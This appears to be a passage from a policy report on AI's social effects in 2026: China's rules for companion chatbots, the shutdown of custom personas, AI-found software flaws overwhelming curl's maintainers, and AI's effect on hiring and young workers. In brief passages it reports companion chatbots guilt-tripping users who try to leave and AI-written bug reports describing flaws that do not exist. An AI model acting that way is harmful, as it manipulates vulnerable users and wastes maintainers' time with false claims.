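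Users must also be able to leave easily, which addresses a known tactic of making them feel guilty for ending a conversation. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, cites foreign research in which companion chatbots did this.

The strictest rules protect minors. Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual relative, even with a parent's permission. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of real life. Guardians can block particular characters, limit spending and receive safety alerts.

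Providers must also assess the safety of their own services and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do this when they launch a service or add a human-like feature, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when it has more than 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report must cover topics including training data, the handling of crises, complaints, users' ages, and how long people use the service. Regulators review the reports once a year and can inspect a company's premises. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filings.

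This assessment combines anticipation with some monitoring, but it is imperfectly suited to rapid iteration. The Measures do not define a "major" change, so a Chinese company that expected an update to be subtle, as OpenAI did in April 2025, might not assess it at all. Just Security also notes that emotional dependence is not a separate item in the assessment, so regulators may see it only indirectly, such as through hours of use. The Measures do not require anyone to publish the reports, so outside researchers may never get to use them.

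### How the draft changed

The Cyberspace Administration had published a draft on 27 December 2025 and invited comments for about a month. The table compares it with the final text, using the draft's translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any human-like service that interacts emotionally with users | Only services offering continuous emotional interaction |
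| Detecting dependence | Provider must be able to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Provider must warn users when it discovers signs of overdependence |
| Threat of suicide | Human operator takes over the chat; provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider offers help and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other services under 14 |
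| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Ban dropped; warnings and guidance instead |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Major safety risk found | Restrict the service, keep records, tell the authorities | Restrict the service, keep records |
| Fines | None specified | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000) |

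The change on training data matters most for the pace of releases. Chinese companies had been using conversations to improve their models unless users opted out. Geopolitechs argued that requiring separate consent would make such data almost unavailable for training, and Singer and Sheehan correctly identified this clause as one the regulator was likely to soften. The draft could have slowed the cycle in which companies use conversations with one model to improve the next. The final text leaves most of that cycle intact, though many of the most intimate conversations, such as those about illness, probably still count as sensitive.

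There were also reasons to drop the human takeover. Keeping staff on call costs money, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user believed was private could make a crisis worse. The weaker duty to detect dependence is harder to defend. A provider that has to act only on what it discovers has a reason not to look hard, although the Measures still require it to be able to give warnings. The final text also omits a draft provision that would have let guardians have a teenager's chats deleted. Geopolitechs had objected that a 16-year-old might lose years of conversations with their only confidant.

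### The shutdowns of July 2026

The companies went further than the rules required. ByteDance's assistant Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had about 166 million. In early July, both companies announced that they would close the feature that let users create and talk to custom characters on 15 July. Tencent had closed the same feature in its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June. The general assistants remained available.

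Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, and cried for days when it disappeared. She compared the loss to a couple being separated by their parents, ABC News reported. Yang Shuming's real boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She cloned his voice and gave a chatbot persona his history and their shared memories. The shutdown notice arrived four days after she finished, and she told 中国新闻周刊 that it felt like losing him again. Some parents, however, were relieved at the shutdown.

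This repeated the GPT-4o episode, except that the cause was a rule meant to prevent dependence. The Measures require companies to give notice before closing a service, if they can, but set no minimum period and do not require them to help dependent users cope with the loss. Doubao let users view and save their old chats until 15 October. Qwen's users lost access at the shutdown, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily report *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (李, 2026). A longer transition, with fewer reminders of the relationship each week, might have been kinder, though nobody seems to have tested one.

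Critics blame the vague wording. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026) that companies had no measurable threshold for deciding when they were inducing addiction or when a user's mood called for human intervention. Platforms also had too many user-made personas to check one by one, and a study aid could become a companion without the company noticing, so closing the whole feature was the safe option. A worker in content safety told 李 that the large companies had also not finished the new safety assessments in time.

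A technical standard could help. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese standards, has proposed three tests for emotional interaction: whether the system actively recognises emotions, whether the results affect its answers, and whether it replies in a structured, empathetic style. Singer and Sheehan explain that a conversation meeting two of the three would fall under the rules. The tests would at least give engineers something to measure. But 郭 (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that when the Measures took effect, an official at China's electronics standards institute was still calling for supporting standards. Issuing the standard first would probably have prevented some of the July closures.

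Defenders reply that the rules leave useful products alone and that the closures are less drastic than they look. Chen Liang, dean of a law school in Chongqing, told Xinhua that the Measures would encourage companies to compete on healthier products instead of on how long they can hold users' attention. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the rules will do much to stop AI companionship, since companies are working on alternatives. ByteDance, for example, has directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Moving personas there separates tools from companions, but it does not clearly make anyone less dependent, and people may spend more time in an app designed for attachment.

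董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures define vulnerable users too simply and should also consider their mental state. This seems right, since a bereaved 30-year-old may be at greater risk than a cheerful pensioner. But a provider can identify such people only by closely examining intimate conversations, and Xin, who broadly supports the Measures, concedes that the balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy is still unsettled. ABC News reports that some Chinese users suspect the government's actual aim is to get women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children, but it cites no direct evidence for this.

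### Enforcement so far

Most of the known enforcement concerns sexual content and children's access. In the spring of 2026, reporters found companion apps on which anyone could skip the youth mode with one tap. One, EchoMe, was no longer in app stores by late May after the local internet regulator intervened, and another, MoMood, suspended its service. Regulators in Shanghai removed 14,000 personas, according to an analyst 冯 quoted. On 20 July the Cyberspace Administration listed vulgar and suggestive AI characters among the targets of a national campaign.

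Much of this began before the Measures took effect, so it is better evidence of regulators' willingness to act than of the new rules' effect. Compliance was also patchy. After 15 July, 冯 still found sexualised characters on one app, including a girl described as 16, even though the app had added identity checks. Just Security notes that minors can get round such checks with an adult's identity or phone number, and that users of the closed personas may move to smaller apps that comply less. The maximum fine, about $30,000, would matter little to ByteDance, so the power to suspend a service is a much stronger deterrent.

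There is no good evidence yet on whether Chinese users have become less dependent on chatbots. A regulator can spot an indecent chatbot character in minutes, but finding out whether people are seeing their friends again would take repeated surveys, starting before the rules took effect.

### American state laws

American states have regulated companion chatbots more narrowly than China has. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to disclose that the chatbot is AI where a reasonable person might be misled. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Laws in Oregon and Washington,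 due to take effect on 1 January 2027, go further for minors by restricting manipulative tactics, such as a chatbot pretending to feel abandoned.

None of these laws generally bans making adults dependent, as China's rules do, and they rely less on checks before launch. California lets companies choose their own safeguards, but individuals can sue for damages if those fail. China prescribes the safeguards and has officials supervise them. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies in September 2025. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

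Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and prescriptive rules for larger-scale threats. Dependence is hard to place in this scheme because it harms individuals, but often too gradually for a lawsuit. A family can sue over a death, but someone who has slowly stopped calling their friends would struggle to prove when the harm began or which of several successive models caused it.

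## Software flaws found faster than they are fixed

Emotional dependence mostly harms people who chose to talk to a chatbot. In 2026 AI also created a lot of work for programmers who had not asked it for anything. These programmers, many of them volunteers, maintain the free software that most other software depends on. AI tools had become good at finding security flaws, which should make everyone safer, but a person still had to confirm and fix each flaw.

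A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, for instance to steal data or take over a computer. AI companies built their models to write and correct code in general, but finding flaws takes much the same skill, because it requires reading code closely and noticing where it does something its author did not expect. As the models got better at programming, they also got better at finding flaws. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

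### The surge of 2026

Researchers and companies register software flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the year's new entries had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The count comes from VulnCheck, an American security company, which believes that researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives the exact count as 100,222 on 13 November. A separate tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

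Specialists did not foresee a rise this large. By mid-year, forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, had raised their original estimate substantially, to roughly 66,000 entries, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By mid-November the actual count was about 50% higher than that forecast. The revised forecast was too low even though it drew on half a year's data and few effects of AI are as easy to count.

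AI does not account for the whole increase. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that two large contributors to the catalogue, GitHub and VulnCheck, had expanded their work and added old records. There is also more software. But companies also saw a surge in flaws to fix in their own products. In spring 2026, Microsoft fixed 167 flaws in one release, close to a record. Anthropic reported in May that Microsoft expected the number of new patches to keep rising for some time.

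### What happened to curl

Microsoft can pay staff to work on the problem, but open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change, often cannot. One of the best documented is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Six people assess its security reports, and none of them is paid for this work (Stenberg, *The 2026 curl team*, 2026).

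In the summer of 2025 the curl team received three or four reports a week, and each took anywhere from hours to several days to assess, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Some were written by AI and described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for valid reports because it had concluded that the money gave people too strong an incentive to find "and make up" problems, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

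Then the reports improved. When someone asked Stenberg online why this had happened so suddenly in March, he answered, under his username bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that the invented reports had practically gone by October, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports that had arrived in recent months.

Better reports meant more work, because an accurate report takes longer to assess than an invented one. By May the team was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. According to a passage that Willison quoted, Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October said that about ten new reports arrived each day during one stretch that month.

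Opponents of AI often advise Stenberg to ignore such reports. He replies that a real flaw endangers curl's users no matter who or what found it. The project also cannot quietly decline to register minor flaws, because someone else could register them through the catalogue's appeals process.

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately, so that maintainers can repair it before attackers hear of it. The curl project was overloaded, so since 26 October it has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help to assess and repair them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but writes that the team saw no way to avoid it.

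The team also signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models search open-source code for flaws. Anthropic had recently found a serious flaw in curl, so there was reason to expect more. On 5 November the team received 45 reports in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team classed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the vulnerability it described.

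Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as valid, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). This is close to the result for curl's batch, in which 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, pointed to a real problem, although the maintainers considered only 11% to be security flaws. The maintainers had recently raised their threshold, while the firms count a flaw as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. AI tools now seem reliable at noticing that something is wrong with a piece of code, but they are much worse at judging whether it matters, which is the judgement that takes up most of a maintainer's time.

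curl is a single project with an unusually frank founder, so its experience may not be typical. But Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), lists more than two dozen others under the same pressure, including Firefox, the Python programming language and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, according to Techzine.

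### Why a backlog keeps growing

A modest rise in reports can overwhelm a team that was coping well. For example, a project whose volunteers can deal with five reports a week would have no backlog while four arrived each week. If the number doubled to eight, the backlog would grow by three a week and reach 78 after half a year. A report that arrived then would wait almost four months.

Recruiting a helper who raises the team's output to six reports a week only reduces the backlog after six months from 78 to 52. Without the helper, even if new reports then fall back to four a week, the team clears just one more report a week than it receives and needs another year and a half to finish the backlog. If about one report in nine describes a real vulnerability, as in curl's batch from Anthropic, then eight or nine of the 78 waiting reports do, and nobody knows which ones until somebody has read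 them.

Finding flaws has also become far cheaper than checking them. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The company estimated that having engineers review them, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000, not including fixes. In open source, the person who runs the scan pays for it, but the review usually falls to other people, who are not paid for their time.

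Anthropic's records show a backlog of unfixed software flaws. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May, and the table compares them with those for 2 November.

| Flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
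| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. These rates are approximate, partly because the company removed duplicates from its November totals. They also exclude flaws that maintainers fixed after learning of them from other people.

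The press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a lower count of fixes. It cited VulnCheck's finding that Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind the dashboard, had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck counted only entries whose status was "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement for its own products.

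Most of the findings have not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376. The company says human review is the bottleneck. It has sent thousands of unreviewed reports straight to maintainers, often because they asked for everything at once. This moves part of the review backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

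### Whether more flaws mean more attacks

According to VulnCheck, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, KIberblick reported. That share amounts to about 670 of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025, and would be about 1,400 of 100,222. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, attackers will exploit twice as many flaws, and the people who run hospitals' or councils' computers will face twice as many emergencies.

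So far the actual rise in exploited flaws seems to have been much smaller, because the share of published flaws that were exploited has fallen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025. If half of 2025's flaws were published in its first six months, roughly 460 were exploited in that period. On that estimate, the number exploited rose by less than a tenth while the number published rose by nearly half. According to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited about 200 of the new flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

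Google's figures are more worrying. Greig (2026) reported in The Record, a security news outlet, that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two must be using different criteria. Neither can count attacks that nobody has noticed.

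Attackers are also exploiting flaws faster, taking 24 hours on average in 2026, down from 72 the year before, according to an adviser at the security company Recorded Future quoted in Carrier Management (2026). Maintainers need about two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Anthropic reports to them, according to Techzine. Keeping a backlog private offers some protection because attackers do not know about most of the flaws in it. But Stenberg's team often gets the same report from several people who ran the same tools, so attackers could find those flaws too.

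The surge therefore seems so far to have harmed maintainers' working lives more than computer security. That could change if their backlogs keep growing, and a project that loses its volunteers will be slow to fix the next serious flaw. Because so many products contain the same free components, the consequences would reach people who have never heard of projects such as curl.

### What defenders have gained

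The argument for finding flaws in bulk is that they already exist and somebody would find them anyway, so it is better if defenders find them first. After Anthropic found a serious flaw in curl, for example, the project released its next version about two weeks early to fix it, and fixed a record number of lesser flaws at the same time.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through staged access, letting selected users have a model before the public. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own code for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 by early June. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and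 fixing flaws several times faster than before.

These are the company's own examples, and the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that it was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The early results still suggest that staged access works best when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the software and employs people to repair it. Open-source projects receive the findings but lack the staff to make the repairs.

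Holding back one model could not have prevented the surge. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's catalogue entries, about 0.5%, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That count excludes flaws that Glasswing's partners quietly fixed in their own products, but most of the new entries came from many other researchers and companies using AI tools. Each had a sensible reason to look for flaws and report them, but together they reported more than the maintainers could handle.

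Even perfect AI-written patches would not speed up the slowest part of dealing with software flaws, which is confirming them. Repairs are usually quick after that. Anthropic included suggested patches with many of its 45 reports to curl. A few were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the repair. Within two weeks the team had dealt with all but eleven of the problems.

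More careful checking by the finder would probably help more. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and verifies each finding before a maintainer sees it. By its own count, it has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. Such careful checking is feasible at that scale, but Anthropic's shortage of reviewers shows how hard it is to do for thousands of findings.

The growth of abilities, one of the three speeds at which AI moves, explains most of this case. Around March 2026, the tools became good enough for strangers to produce accurate reports in bulk, which mattered more than the number of new models. Frequent releases may still prolong the strain, because each stronger model can search the same code again and find flaws the last one missed. Stenberg expects the load to increase before the wave of reports eventually slows as old flaws run out.

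### Untested ideas in science

The same imbalance could arise in research. If AI helps scientists think up hypotheses faster but experiments take as long as before, untested ideas pile up, much as curl's reports did. How far this happens probably depends on the field, especially on whether scientists can test an idea on a computer or have to spend months growing cells.

An untested hypothesis is much less dangerous than an unrepaired software flaw because nobody can exploit it. A laboratory with more ideas than it can test may also pick better ones. The surplus becomes a problem when choosing among the ideas takes up the hours that AI saved, or when testing many plausible ideas delays the test of a good one. Funders who want more discoveries may therefore get more from paying for laboratory time and technicians than from buying tools that generate more hypotheses.

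## Hiring and first jobs

AI has made job applications much easier to write without making them easier for employers to judge. A job seeker can now have a chatbot write a polished letter for each of fifty vacancies in an afternoon. The developers of writing tools wanted to save people time and did not intend to make letters less useful to employers. Some economists suspect that AI is also making first jobs scarcer, which developers did not intend either, though at least one foresaw it. In 2025, Fortune reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

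### Why a letter used to mean something

Anyone can claim to be right for a job, so an employer has little reason to believe the claim. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an action that takes effort can be more convincing than a claim, provided it takes less effort for capable people than for others. Economists call such an action a signal.

Suppose a small business wants a website, and sending a letter tailored to its needs improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth $10. A capable programmer sees what the business needs and writes the letter in 15 minutes. A weaker one has to puzzle over the advert and takes an hour. If both value their time at $20 an hour, the letter costs the capable programmer $5 and the weaker one $20, so only the capable one writes it. The employer can then identify the capable programmer by the letter, even if the letter has no other use. Once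 a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, both applicants send one, and it no longer helps the employer choose between them.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire freelancers for one-off tasks. They studied coding jobs, for which each applicant sends a short written proposal and a bid of between $30 and $250. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job advert, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. The site had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and the researchers could see which proposals came from it.

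Before language models came into wide use, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and applicants who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Once the models were widely used, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

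To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before language models, then simulated the same market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because employers had little other evidence of ability. Reputation on the site and other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able freelancers also tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage once applicants could compete only on price.

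Those two percentages come from a simulation, and nobody has observed them in actual hiring. The simulated market is also an extreme case, because a real employer who stops trusting letters can set a test or arrange a call. Even in the simulation, the harm was mostly unfairness to capable people, and the total value the market produced fell by only 1%. Employers came out slightly ahead because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers, while freelancers as a group lost about 4%.

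Cui, Dias and Ye studied Freelancer.com at about the same time in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). They used an older statistical method, instead of a language model, to compare the wording of cover letters and adverts. Because both teams used the same site, their work cannot show whether letters have lost their value in fields such as nursing or accountancy, where employers usually interview people before hiring.

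People applying for their first job may lose the most. Employers who no longer learn much from cover letters will probably give more weight to references and past work, and first-time applicants have little of either.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on first jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who updated it in August. They used anonymised records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They followed the same firms throughout so that firms joining or leaving ADP could not distort the trend.

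Researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. This 19% shortfall was up from 15% in July 2025.

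Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment across the firms rose by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them at a higher rate. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The link with AI looks strongest when occupations are compared by how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people hand over to Claude entirely and which they work on with its help. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people commonly handed tasks over. This relationship weakened steadily with age and practically vanished among workers over 50. Where people mainly used AI as a helper, employment held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and less good at what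 they learn from years of practice.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which samples the whole country, showed a gap of only about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's data. The two sources differ most on education, health and public administration, but agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The 19% figure therefore seems reasonable for office work at sizeable firms, but is probably too high for young Americans in general.

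### Other possible causes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Many firms, especially in technology, had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either change could have made employers cautious about hiring beginners. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found similar declines in young people's hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom, starting in 2022. This timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline, because hardly any firm could have changed its hiring plans in the few weeks of 2022 that followed ChatGPT's launch.

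But the explanations lead to different predictions, several of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check. The table uses their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Before any adjustment, young people's employment growth differed between the two groups by about 18 percentage points.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the payroll data show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Jobs sensitive to interest rates suffer most, and the gap stops widening as rates fall | Adjusting for sensitivity leaves the gap at 18 points, and it kept widening |
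| Pandemic over-hiring | The gap stops widening once exposed jobs are back to their earlier position | They were back by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further |
| Remote work | The gap appears only in jobs that people can do from home | It appears in other jobs too, and adjusting for remote work leaves 15 points |
| A weaker market for graduates | The gap disappears between jobs that employ similar shares of graduates | It halves to about 9 points |

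The evidence against over-hiring as an explanation is fairly strong, and removing technology firms or computing jobs from the data makes little difference to the results. The interest-rate test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers' measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss the effect of higher interest rates on an advertising agency or a software start-up. Economists disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job adverts, concluded that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI.

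Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. When the researchers adjusted for education, interest rates and remote work together, the remaining gap of 8 points could have been due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI may hurt graduates by doing the work they learned at university. Payroll data alone cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers did find a gap in occupations that employ few graduates, such as clerical work, so a bad job market for graduates cannot fully explain the results.

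A better test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. The Stanford team could not do this because ADP's records hide the firms' identities. Even with names, the comparison would be difficult, because firms do not adopt AI at random. For example, in a Banque de France survey of euro-area firms (2026), the heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. Perhaps AI helped them to expand, or perhaps expanding firms had more money to spend on it. The most convincing evidence would come from a large employer that introduced an AI tool in its branches in random order and counted how many trainees each branch took on afterwards.

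### France and Canada

French evidence on young workers is more limited than American evidence, but it points in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a study from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), notes an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, among other trends that could be linked to AI.

France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in computer programming had started to fall over the previous two years, in France and in the United States, while the value the sector produced was still rising. If customers had stopped buying software, output should have fallen too. Rising output with fewer workers would be expected if AI were doing some of the work, but a firm that had hired too many people in 2021 could also cut some of them without producing less.

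According to a study by France's DG Trésor, researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. DG Trésor also warns that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Employers' announcements are therefore poor evidence of whether AI is causing job losses.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, whereas in the American data, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew.

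An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, as Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes. Mehdi and Frenette, who wrote the study, could not tell whether recent trends reflected AI, post-pandemic adjustment, rapid population changes, trade tensions with the United States or some combination of these.

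AI may still have affected young Canadians. An extra loss in jobs exposed to AI is harder to detect when the whole market for beginners is weak, and the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get work. But the Canadian results show that anyone who looked only at exposed jobs could easily blame AI for a decline that would have happened anyway.

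### Where the next experts would come from

If AI accounts for much of the American gap, the damage could extend well beyond the people who miss out on a first job.

A junior accountant or programmer usually does routine work that a senior colleague can check quickly. The junior learns by doing this work, which also pays for part of their salary. If AI does the work for less, hiring a trainee pays off only after several years, and by then the trainee may have left for a competitor that offers a higher salary. Each firm can then save money by recruiting people trained elsewhere instead of training its own. If most firms do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit. No single firm can prevent the shortage by training more juniors, because it would bear the cost while its rivals shared the benefit.

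This shortage of senior workers is a projection, and nobody has observed it yet. A simple example shows why it would be hard to notice in time. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 beginners a year, and half of them stay, become senior after ten years and then work for another 25. That gives a steady total of 12,500 seniors. If the yearly intake then fell by 19% and stayed there, the number of seniors would not start to fall for ten years.

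For the first ten years the number of seniors does not change. After 15 years it is down by 475, or about 4%, which an employer might put down to an ordinary tight market. Even if the profession then restored its full intake at once, the shortage would grow for another ten years, to about 11%, because the smaller year groups already hired would still be reaching senior level. This is the Collingridge dilemma with a particularly long delay, since once the harm is visible it can be repaired only by waiting for full-sized year groups to become senior.

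The projection rests on assumptions that may prove wrong, the most doubtful being that the profession will still need 12,500 seniors. If models continue to improve as they have in 2026, AI may take over much of the senior work too, in which case a smaller intake would not be a mistake. AI might also teach beginners faster, so that they need five years of practice instead of ten. If experienced people became scarce, their pay would rise, which would give firms a reason to train more of them and use contracts to keep them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that past waves of technology, including computers, ended with more jobs and higher wages once workers had adjusted.

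Employers are already discussing the risk. In Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026), experts warn of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders breaks down. A government that took the projection seriously could track the number of trainees in each profession now, before a shortage of senior staff appears. It could also subsidise training, as many countries do for apprenticeships. Subsidies would be a fairly low-risk precaution, since young people would benefit from the training even if the shortage never came.

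### What sets the pace

The shortfall in young people's employment has widened steadily, by roughly half a percentage point a month, according to Fortune (2026). It has not jumped noticeably when a company releases a better model. This suggests that how quickly firms adopt AI matters more than the number of releases.

Surveys of AI use fit that view. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of Canadian workers used generative AI in their jobs in the year to March 2026. The share ranged from 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services to 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. In France, about two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, but mainly in support functions. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 firms for the Banque de France and found that only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains.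 The firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, so most of the impact may be still to come.

Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell furthest, by about 19%, in the US states where people use Claude most. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

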